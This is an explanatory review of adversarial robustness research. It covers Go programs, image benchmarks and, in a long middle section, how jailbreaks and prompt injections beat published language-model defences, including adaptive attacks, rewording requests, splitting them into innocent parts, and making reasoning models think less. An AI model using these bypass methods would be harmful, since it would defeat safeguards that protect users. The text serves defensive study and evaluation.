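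The board game Go is a testbed without images or a distance measure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, yet they lose to amateurs. Their main strategy, the *cyclic attack*, is to lead KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then capture it. This works because KataGo misjudges how safe such shapes are. Human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

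Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because robustness should be easy to achieve there. The programs are far better than people on average, the rules allow the attacker only a limited set of moves, and playing well already means playing well against an opponent. The attacker in their tests can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights. They judge robustness by three standards instead of an Lp ball. A program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an attacker to beat it should take a lot of computation, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more computation per move.

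Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made cyclic positions to its training, and the resulting version never lost to the original adversary. After further training against this version, the adversary won 92% of games, using 8% as much computation as the defence. The second defence was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defended program examines before each move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play.

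| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones for nothing | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic, from an attacker outside the series | 512 | 81% |

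The attacker from outside the series used less than 5% of the defender's training computation. People find the variations on the ring minor and about equally easy to answer, but each defence learned to stop little beyond the versions it was trained on. Adversarial training on images has a similar weakness, and finding it in Go makes it less likely that the Lp ball is the cause. The defences did generally weaken attacks when the program searched more.

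Go avoids two disputes that affect the image benchmark. The rules determine who won, so there are no invalid examples, and nobody has to defend a particular budget. But testing takes much more computing. One attacker needed 500 days on a single graphics processor to win 60% of games against a defender using a modest amount of search. As with the image benchmark, high robustness scores can also be misleading. Three of the nine defenders seemed unusually robust until the final attacker beat them as well. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training, much as PGD gets stuck on a model with obfuscated gradients.

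## What has the testbed taught about defending language models and agents?

Chatbots and agents run on *large language models*, networks that developers train to continue text and then to refuse certain requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets such a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Both are adversarial examples, but neither has to be a small change to an existing input. If the Lp benchmark has been a useful testbed, some of what researchers learned on it should help defend against these attacks.

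### Testing with attacks built for the defence

After many defences were broken, image researchers learned to test each one with an attack designed for it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that language model researchers had largely abandoned this practice. They usually tested a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general attack program run with little computing power and not adapted to the defence.

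The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences. They used automated methods and human testers, adapted their attacks to each defence, and did not try to limit how much computing they used. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Attack success rate in the re-test |
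|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% on all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that screens inputs or outputs | 4 | Over 90% on three, 71% on the other |
| A hidden check that attackers supposedly don't know | 2 | Every case on one; 76% on the other, or 95% when attackers knew how it worked |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because the team mostly kept each defence's original test conditions. The team also gave its attack program the screening models' confidence scores, which a company could keep secret, and accepts that such screens still stop unsophisticated attackers. The results show that these defences fail against a determined, well-informed opponent, but the team did not set out to measure how often they would fail against ordinary misuse.

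Nasr and colleagues explain the second group's failure by comparing it with image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, never made it robust to stronger attacks. Classifiers became robust only when they were trained on new attacks at every step, and then only to the kind of attack used in training. All three defences in the group had learned mainly from attacks that their developers already knew how to produce.

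But automatic testing hasn't carried over well from images to language models. PGD finds adversarial images far more reliably than a person could, so a leaderboard can rely on an automatic test like AutoAttack. With language models, people still do better than programs. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the team's search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition, between them, succeeded every time. A defence that survives every automatic attack has therefore passed a much weaker test than a classifier that survives AutoAttack.

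The older lesson about matching the attack to the defence does hold. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama 3 model protected by a filter that rejects text unlike ordinary language. An attack built against the model alone succeeded 8% of the time, while one built against the model and filter together, with the same budget, succeeded 88% of the time. Nearly all the deterministic defences they tested fell to about 0% robustness.

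Defences that randomly alter the input still appeared to withstand 62% to 88% of the attacks. Chen and colleagues distrust these figures because they think the randomness makes successful attacks harder to find without removing them, a problem image researchers called obfuscated gradients.

They therefore adapted randomised smoothing to text. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The smoothed system makes many copies of a request, randomly replaces some tokens in each, and uses a detector to judge whether each copy is harmful. An attacker who replaces a few tokens can change the average of these judgements only by a limited amount, so the researchers can calculate how many replacements are guaranteed not to change the verdict. This number is an L0 budget, counted in tokens instead of colour values.

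For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered 2.02 replaced tokens on average. A detector based on Llama 3 averaged 6.41 tokens in an easier setting, where the attacker could change only a block of tokens at the end. The proofs are sound, but an attacker can usually rewrite the whole request. A two-token limit is probably even less realistic for jailbreaks than an 8/255 limit is for phishing pages.

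### Norm balls inside a language model

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every training example, and attacks on text are slow to compute. An attacker can change a colour value in an image slightly and see whether the loss rises, but can't change a word by a small amount in the same way. The usual method, GCG, tries many replacement tokens and can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce one attack. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless trained a model on such attacks using a method called R2D2, which reduced the search to about 2,570 evaluations per attack.

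Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search over words. The first thing a language model does with a token is look up its *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. For each training example, the method, called CAT, does the following:

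1. Take a harmful request x, a safe answer y (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer ŷ.
2. Run ten rounds of gradient steps on the embeddings of the request to make ŷ more likely. Each token's embedding may move by a distance ε, measured in L2. The researchers set ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding.
3. Adjust the weights so that, with the altered embeddings, y becomes more likely and ŷ less likely.
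4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

With δ for the change to the embeddings, and an ordinary question and answer marked by u, the training minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

averaged over the examples. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

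Chatbot users can't submit these altered embeddings, because they don't correspond to any words. The ball is as artificial as the one RobustBench uses, and training inside it is worthwhile only if the robustness carries over to real text.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that much of the robustness gained by training against embedding attacks carried over to text attacks, in five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request, succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against a model of the same family trained with CAT. No attack in the main tests succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, after CAPO training. The same fine-tuning without the embedding attacks did not improve robustness, so the attacks were responsible. CAT and CAPO also took at least 299 times less computation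 than R2D2.

These results call for caution because the researchers tested only 40 harmful requests, so a success rate of 10% means four requests. PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and another model after CAT training. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and to GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce.

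Here too, more robust models performed worse in general. Larger values of ε made the models harder to attack but lowered their scores on a general knowledge test, and at one extreme a model was robust but useless. Models trained with R2D2 and with the new methods also learned to react to the style of a request. The harmful training examples were nearly all commands, and the R2D2 model refused the harmless command "Tell me a story" but was more willing to answer politely worded questions, whether or not they were harmful. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless commands, but the researchers noticed the same sensitivity in them. Rewording a request changes many tokens at once, so it moves the request far outside the balls used in training, much as shifting an image by one pixel moves it far outside an Lp ball.

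Later work has tried to explain why training on embedding attacks also helps against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses simplified language models and derives a bound on their error under text attacks, which shrinks as the radius of the embedding attacks in training grows. This fits the experiments, though real models are much more complicated than the ones in the proof. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers have started adding a few text attacks back into the training, which suggests that embedding attacks alone leave gaps.

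*Latent adversarial training* moves the attack deeper. It alters the numbers that a model computes in one of its inner layers, written H below, and trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss inside a ball around H:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde H-H(x)\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),y\big)$$

where λ sets how much the attacked loss counts. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight rounds of PGD take up about two-thirds of the computation. They reduced the total by 29.6% on average by computing the attacks on a smaller, pruned copy of the model and training only 0.0118% as many parameters. The resulting models were moderately less robust.

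They also found that repairing only the last token's activations did not work. Language models combine information from earlier tokens at every layer, so changes to those tokens also affect the last one. Their experiments used language models that classify text, a task much closer to image classification than running a chatbot is.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested used training inside a norm ball, so their results neither confirm nor refute these gains.

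### Robust image encoders

In vision-language models the benchmark's technique applies almost unchanged, because an attacker really can alter the pixels. These models use an *image encoder* to turn a picture into numbers that the language model can process, and the encoder often comes from CLIP. Robust CLIP, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, applies adversarial training to the encoder alone. With φ₀ for the original encoder and φ for the new one, it minimises

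$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Training searches for the small change to a picture that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture, then reduces that distance. This requires no labels. Because the new encoder's outputs stay close to the old ones, a developer can put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part. But an encoder that hardly reacts to small changes can't reproduce every detail of the original's output, so training has to balance robustness against closeness to the original.

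Training large robust encoders is feasible for anyone with enough money. Zaremba and colleagues point to a 2024 image model by Wang and colleagues that has about a billion parameters and was trained on about five billion examples. On ImageNet, it has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy at 4/255. That robust accuracy is about nine points above the best ImageNet score on RobustBench in July 2026.

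An agent with such an encoder should be harder to hijack through altered pixels, though not through readable text.

### Why there is no ball for jailbreaks

Rando and colleagues explain why limiting attackers to small changes made sense for images but doesn't for jailbreaks. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, so the rules have to stop the attacker from replacing it. A jailbreak aims for an output the model should never produce, whatever the input, so there is no reason to limit what the attacker sends.

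Even a rule that lets the attacker enter any input needs exceptions. A user who types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has produced a forbidden output but learned nothing from the model. Researchers also increasingly allow the attacker to retrain the model. This would make no sense with an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain it can make it inaccurate.

The forbidden output has no formal definition either. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking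 instructions would work.

Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email its user never asked for. But testing it properly requires a realistic agent with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, and the attacker can write anything, as with jailbreaking.

The table compares the two kinds of problem, drawing on Rando and colleagues and on *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025).

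| | Image benchmarks | Language-model defences |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | Harmful or unauthorised behaviour, often as another model judges it |
| What the attacker may change | The image, within a budget | Any text, and sometimes the model itself |
| Best attacks | Automatic | Often made by people |
| Access for researchers | Usually full | Often only through a service that may change without notice |
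| Cost of defending | Lower clean accuracy | Less usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks |

Schwinn and colleagues add that a standard check on robustness tests no longer works for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by substituting a different picture, so a test in which that attacker fails must be faulty. Automatic attacks on language models can fail even with no limit on the input, because the search is too weak, so a failed attack could mean either that the defence is strong or that the test is faulty.

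### Simpler problems or the real one

Schwinn and colleagues propose that some researchers work on smaller problems with clear answers. A benchmark could test a single narrow behaviour, such as whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, instead of mixing toxicity, unfairness and copyright violations in one score. A program can check for slurs without a judge. They also want researchers to use shared leaderboards and to work with open models instead of the newest commercial systems.

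Another of their proposals tests the strength of an attack without having to define harm. A developer trains a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular secret input, and the attack has to extract the key. The researchers know that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails, its search was too weak. The check that would have exposed the problem with "Ensemble everything everywhere" similarly guarantees that there is an adversarial example to find. But if the secret is as hard to guess as a good password, even an excellent attack will fail, and the result will have no bearing on jailbreaks.

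The strongest objection is that researchers may end up solving only the simplified problem. Schwinn and colleagues raise it themselves, citing image classifiers that resisted Lp attacks but failed on colour changes, simulated weather and stickers. They also cite the finding that politely worded requests get past many models. Four of them had worked on the embedding-space study that reported this weakness. That study's researchers found it by chatting with their models, after the automatic attacks had missed it.

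Rando and colleagues describe, but do not share, the opposing view that researchers could easily have limited jailbreaks to a fixed number of added words but chose to study the real problem instead. Jailbreaks may also be easier to prevent than image classification errors. "Guacamole" is the right answer for some images, but a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, so a defender can check the output for that explanation.

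Schwinn and colleagues agree that this gives defenders an opportunity. Early attempts to detect altered images looked for faint noise and mostly failed, and a label such as "cat" gives a monitor nothing to inspect. But a second model can recognise the meaning of a harmful request or a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They also worry that companies now rely on layers of undisclosed defences, which protect users but which outsiders can't test properly.

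The two sides partly disagree about what counts as progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say that their worst-case robustness has barely improved. A chatbot that insults people less often is an improvement even if a determined user can still provoke an insult, but if a model could help someone make a weapon, a single successful jailbreak may be enough to cause serious harm. The image benchmark scores a model by its worst result on each picture, which suits the weapon case much better than the chatbot case.

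Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test language-model defences as thoroughly as image defences, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks inefficient. Nasr and colleagues then broke 12 defences in one paper. That doesn't refute the prediction, since many of the team worked at companies with far more computing power than most universities.

### Does more reasoning help?

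Reasoning models work through a problem step by step in text before they answer, and a developer can let them work for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training the models against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that tried to make it give a wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because it couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

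They also let the attacker set some of the model's embeddings directly. With no size limit, the attacker's embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary ones, and a handful was enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. When the researchers capped the length at that of an average embedding, longer reasoning helped again. This is another use of a norm limit as a testbed, since no outside user could carry out the attack.

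Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They still found successful prompts at the highest level, but it took 22.6 attempts on average, about twice the 11.0 needed at the lowest. The averages for the three middle levels were between 15.6 and 16.8. When retried at other levels, prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

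Longer reasoning did not help where the rules were vague. When an attack program could reword a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The rewording often removed the stated bad intention, so answering arguably no longer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to a mismatch between the judge's standard and the model's rules, not to a failure of robustness. They may be right, but the experiment can't settle it because nobody had defined exactly which answers were forbidden, a difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe.

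The reasoning itself gives attackers a new target. Some prompts made the models reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this than o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, probably because the model was stuck in an unproductive loop.

A small image test links this work to the leaderboards. The researchers gave a version of o1 images that others had altered by up to 16/255 in L-infinity to fool Google's Bard chatbot. These images had also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. More reasoning improved the model's accuracy on both the altered images and the originals. But the images weren't made to fool o1, so the test shows only that reasoning helps against attacks made for another model. It would not count as an adaptive evaluation on RobustBench or by Nasr and colleagues' standard.

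Reasoning still has two advantages over adversarial training. The developer doesn't have to guess in advance which changes an attacker will make, and the model gets better at ordinary tasks instead of worse.

### A budget measured in computation

If inputs have no natural limit, a benchmark can limit the attacker's effort instead. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and plot the share of successful jailbreaks against that total. One pass through a model takes roughly 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. The resulting curves resemble those that Scionis and colleagues drew for images, with computation in place of ε. They also distinguish a model that is jailbroken on the first attempt from one that is jailbroken on the tenth, whereas a single success rate after ten attempts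 would be the same for both.

Measuring robustness by the computation an attack needs favors larger models, a bias that an Lp budget lacks. Reaching a 50% success rate with a gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size, which also increases the defender's computation on every ordinary request.

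The study also found that safety training can strengthen a model against one attack and weaken it against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. Within ten attempts, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. The gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

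## What would a saturated leaderboard show?

A leaderboard is *saturated* when its scores are as high as they can get and no longer distinguish models. The photograph leaderboards are well short of this, since the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Researchers came much closer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. How the leading MNIST models behave outside that budget is good evidence of how much a high score guarantees.

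### A nearly full score on digits

Madry and colleagues reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an adversarially trained MNIST network kept over 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and a CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", released the MNIST network and ran a contest to attack it. By 2018 the best attack within the rules had only reduced its accuracy to 88.79%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported an MNIST network that was 99.26% accurate without an attack and 96.34% accurate under attack, a difference of about three digits in every 100.

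Part of this success comes from MNIST itself, in which nearly every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding every pixel to the nearer extreme undoes the attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary network with rounded inputs was about as robust as Madry's, without any adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) found that building threshold filters into a network made it more robust at every training budget tested. A network can therefore score well by ignoring shades of grey, without learning anything more about the shapes of digits.

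Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested this suspicion in three norms in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), scoring each digit image by whichever of many attacks worked best on it. They also built a classifier that uses *analysis by synthesis*. It learns a separate image generator for each of the ten digits, searches each generator's possible outputs for the closest match to a new image, and picks the digit whose generator best accounts for the image.

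| Model | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Madry's network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding alone raises an ordinary network's score on the contest's own measure from 0% to 64%, which is less than *Ensemble Adversarial Training* implies but still most of the way to Madry's score. Madry's network ranks first in L-infinity but last in L0. Changing four pixels fooled it on half of the digits, while fooling the ordinary network as often took nine. One would expect this of a network that relies on thresholds, because any pixel an attacker pushes past the threshold counts as fully white. An L2 budget of 1.5 is enough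 to raise nine black pixels to 0.5, since 9 × 0.5² = 1.5².

Madry and colleagues found that their network also resisted L2 attacks, which typically needed a change of length above 5 to succeed. Schott and colleagues reduced that length to 1.4 with an attack that uses no gradients.

The scores for analysis by synthesis are less certain than the others because the model runs a search each time it classifies an image. The search hides the model's gradients from attackers, and Schott and colleagues concede that this may have given it an unfair advantage. RobustBench would not accept a model that works this way.

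### What the digit models did outside the rule

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, fooled Madry's network without using its weights. They built their images on three undefended networks of the same design, keeping the combined L1 and L2 size of the changes small. With changes of average L1 size 34, the images fooled the defended network 94.5% of the time. PGD needed changes about eight times as large in L1 to fool it almost every time. Some pixels in Sharma and Chen's images changed by nearly their whole range, yet the images looked much less distorted than PGD's.

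*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack now in AutoAttack, confirms the weakness. At an L1 budget of 10, an MNIST network trained for L-infinity robustness kept 2.4% accuracy against FAB and 70.3% against PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have made it look fairly robust in L1.

Gilmer and colleagues defeated Madry's MNIST defence on every digit by changing only the background. They also defeated it by drawing random lines, which took a median of six tries and required no access to the network's weights, design or training data.

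A larger Lp ball would not fix this, because the background attack's images were so far from the originals in every Lp norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that better defences under the standard rules were unlikely to stop the attack.

Madry's method also did badly without an attacker. For *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) made 15 altered versions of the test set, with changes such as blur, fog, stripes and scribbles that leave the digits readable. An ordinary network averaged 91.2% accuracy on them and an adversarially trained one 80.1%. On brightened images, the ordinary network scored 97.3%, the adversarially trained one 44.6%, and another adversarially trained network 10.4%. Mu and Gilmer attribute this drop to the threshold, which a brighter background can cross.

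The networks differed in design, which may explain some of the gap, and the adversarially trained ones did better on images reduced to outlines. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops on these images after adversarial training. Schott and colleagues' classifier resisted attacks in several norms, but it averaged 82.5%, so that resistance did not make it reliable on ordinary disturbances either.

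Results on MNIST are an imperfect guide to results on photographs. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding their pixels to black or white would destroy much of the picture, and nobody knows of an equally simple trick that works on them. Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training improves accuracy on a similar set of altered CIFAR-10 images. A high CIFAR-10 score would therefore be harder to get by exploiting a quirk of the data.

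### A score above what people can reach

Tramèr and colleagues' work on invariance adds a stronger reason to doubt the MNIST record. At a budget of 0.3, people gave a new label to 21% of the digits altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand. If those digits were typical, a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most about 74% to 79%. The network that scored 96.34% is far above that, so it must keep the original label on many altered digits that people would relabel.

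The conflict grows with the budget. Sharma and Chen had found that ordinary adversarial training on MNIST collapsed to 11.35% accuracy at larger budgets, presumably because the network predicted "1" every time, since 1s make up that share of the test set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes a training method that reached 90% at a budget of 0.4, where a network trained at 0.3 reached only 15%. But at 0.4 a person could change the label of 88% of digits by hand. Either PGD, the only attack used in that test, missed most of the failures, or the network's predictions stayed the same when the digit's true label changed.

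On these digits, then, higher scores stopped reflecting better judgement about 20 points below the top score. The same could happen on CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score near 90%. That estimate may be too high, because the attacks they used were aimed at a network. An attack on a classifier that labelled images exactly as people do would search the ball for images that mislead people, and would probably find more of them. A human-like model might therefore rank below one that keeps its labels fixed within the ball.

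### Three ways to fill the photograph leaderboards

Scores on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet could stop rising because the remaining failures are images that people misread too. Researchers could test this by asking people to label the attacked images that defeat the top models. If people did no better than the models, the leaderboard would have nothing left to measure. That hasn't happened yet, since people correctly labelled about 64% of the images that defeated Bartoldson and colleagues' model.

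A plateau at the human level would support a narrow claim, that the models err inside the ball about as often as people do. It would not reveal whether they err on the same images, or how they behave outside the ball. To learn that, researchers would have to distinguish a model that has only learned to satisfy the rule, as the MNIST networks did, from one that has acquired human-like judgement. Several checks would help:

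| Check | Model that only satisfies the rule | Model with human-like judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the attacks that succeed | Meaningless patterns fool it | The picture has begun to resemble another class |
| Show it images that people have relabelled | It keeps the old label | It changes its label as people do |
| Use other norms, altered backgrounds, lines or fog | Accuracy drops where people's doesn't | Accuracy drops only where people's does |
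| Alter random noise until it is confident | The result still looks like noise | The result looks like the class |

The first check is close to Schott and colleagues' definition of a solved MNIST, which requires at least 99% clean accuracy and adversarial examples that look as if they could belong to either class. Madry's network met neither condition. The L2 changes needed to fool it were visible but made little sense to people, and it classified certain unrecognisable images as digits with over 90% confidence.

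The leading CIFAR-10 models give mixed results. Some successful attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' model turned the picture into a recognisable object of another class. But L-infinity training gives little protection against L1 attacks, and most of the images that Salvatore and colleagues built from noise still looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the main directions in which those images varied matched those of real photographs hardly better than chance, even for robust models.

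If a model only satisfies the rule, its score supports claims about attackers who are confined to the ball. An ad network that must show a particular advert, and can change it only slightly, is close to being such an attacker. The developer of an ad-blocker could tell users that attacks of that size rarely work, but could not promise the same about attacks that use transparent rows and columns or a new version of a logo. For agents, such a model would prevent one type of attack, faint changes to pixels, as long as attackers stay within the budget.

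If a model judged images as people do, that would support a much stronger claim about its security. To fool the model, an attacker would have to make an image that also misleads people, so cropped logos and warped text would no longer work on their own. The phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample would lose most of their methods, since a victim has to recognise the brand for the scam to work. But an attacker could still steal an account or tamper with the software that prepares images for the model.

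A model that saturated the leaderboard would be evidence about capable AI systems, because it would show that training can give a network a human concept that survives a determined search for exceptions. Nobody has yet shown this for photographs. The result would cover concepts people agree on, such as "horse", but would be weaker evidence about contested ones, such as "harmful". Better perception would also not prevent attacks in which an agent obeys a malicious instruction written in plain text, because the agent has usually read the instruction accurately.

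### How many tries does the attacker get?

A high score protects some defenders much better than others, because many attackers can try again. Suppose the attacker can use any error at all and can keep drawing fresh images. If the model's robust accuracy is r and the attacker draws k images, the chance that at least one of them fools the model is

$$1-r^{k}$$

| Robust accuracy | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 100 images |
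|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (about the best on CIFAR-10) | 26% | 78% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 90% (about the estimated human level) | 10% | 41% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 96.34% (the MNIST network) | 4% | 17% | 31% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

Even a model at the estimated human level would probably fail on at least one of ten images. If the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, an attacker needs about ten times as many images to have the same chance of success. To limit an attacker who draws 1,000 images to a 1% chance of success, a model would need a robust accuracy of about 99.999%.

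The formula assumes that the images are drawn independently from the same source as the test images. Attacking the same image again doesn't count as a new try, because robust accuracy already reflects the strongest attack found on each image. If the images resemble each other, like successive frames of one video, failures will cluster and the chance of at least one failure will be lower than the formula gives. If attacks succeed on either all the images or none, a model with 74% robust accuracy fails with probability 26% however many images the attacker draws. An attacker who can guess which images are fragile will succeed more often than the table shows.

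The formula also assumes an attacker as capable as the benchmark's, who has the weights. That attacker can test images on their own computer and submit only the one that works, so the defender can't stop the attack by limiting attempts. A weaker attacker, who must query the live system, will often miss failures that exist and may get banned while searching.

A perfect score would not eliminate this risk. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and a model that resisted attack on all of them could still fail on up to about 0.03% of new ones, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 2,300 new images for an even chance of success. To rule out rarer failures, developers would need a larger test set or certificates computed for each input as it arrives.

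The arithmetic is even less favourable for language models. Their attackers can write any input they like instead of drawing from a fixed collection, so no test set gives a reliable value for r.

### What a stalled leaderboard would show

Scores could also stop rising well below the human level, and those on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard may already have done so, since its best entry dates from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that the lack of a strong defence for such a simple dataset suggests robustness may be impractical or even impossible for *foundation models*, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

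Their compute estimates point to a limit of the current method. Training their best model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, even with unlimited training images. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations. Reaching human level at sorting tiny images into ten classes would take about 25 million times as many.

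Nobody will close the gap by scaling up current adversarial training. But the estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from it that the field needs more efficient algorithms and better network designs, not that the task is impossible. The people in their study show that a much higher score is attainable.

A stall may also reflect a lack of effort. Many image robustness researchers have moved to language models, and not every strong model appears on RobustBench. The ImageNet model that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, for example, is well ahead of the leaderboard's best entry. Stalled scores are better evidence of difficulty if well-funded teams are still trying to improve them.

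CIFAR-10's small training set of 50,000 photographs may not explain the failure, so foundation models, which train on vastly more data, could fail on harder problems too. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures, yet Salvatore and colleagues found that the sets of images it confidently matches to a given caption are about as oversized as an ordinary classifier's. They suspect that language models have the same weakness, with enormous numbers of gibberish sequences that make a given next word likely.

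A stall in progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that a large network will remain vulnerable to attack, which is a reason to surround it with monitors and limit what it may do.

Success on a toy problem is a poor guide to success on a harder one. Madry and colleagues had good reason to be encouraged by 89% robust accuracy on MNIST, and the score held up under the contest's rules. But much of that gain came from a property of the digits that photographs don't share, and nine years later the best CIFAR-10 entry is at 73.71%.
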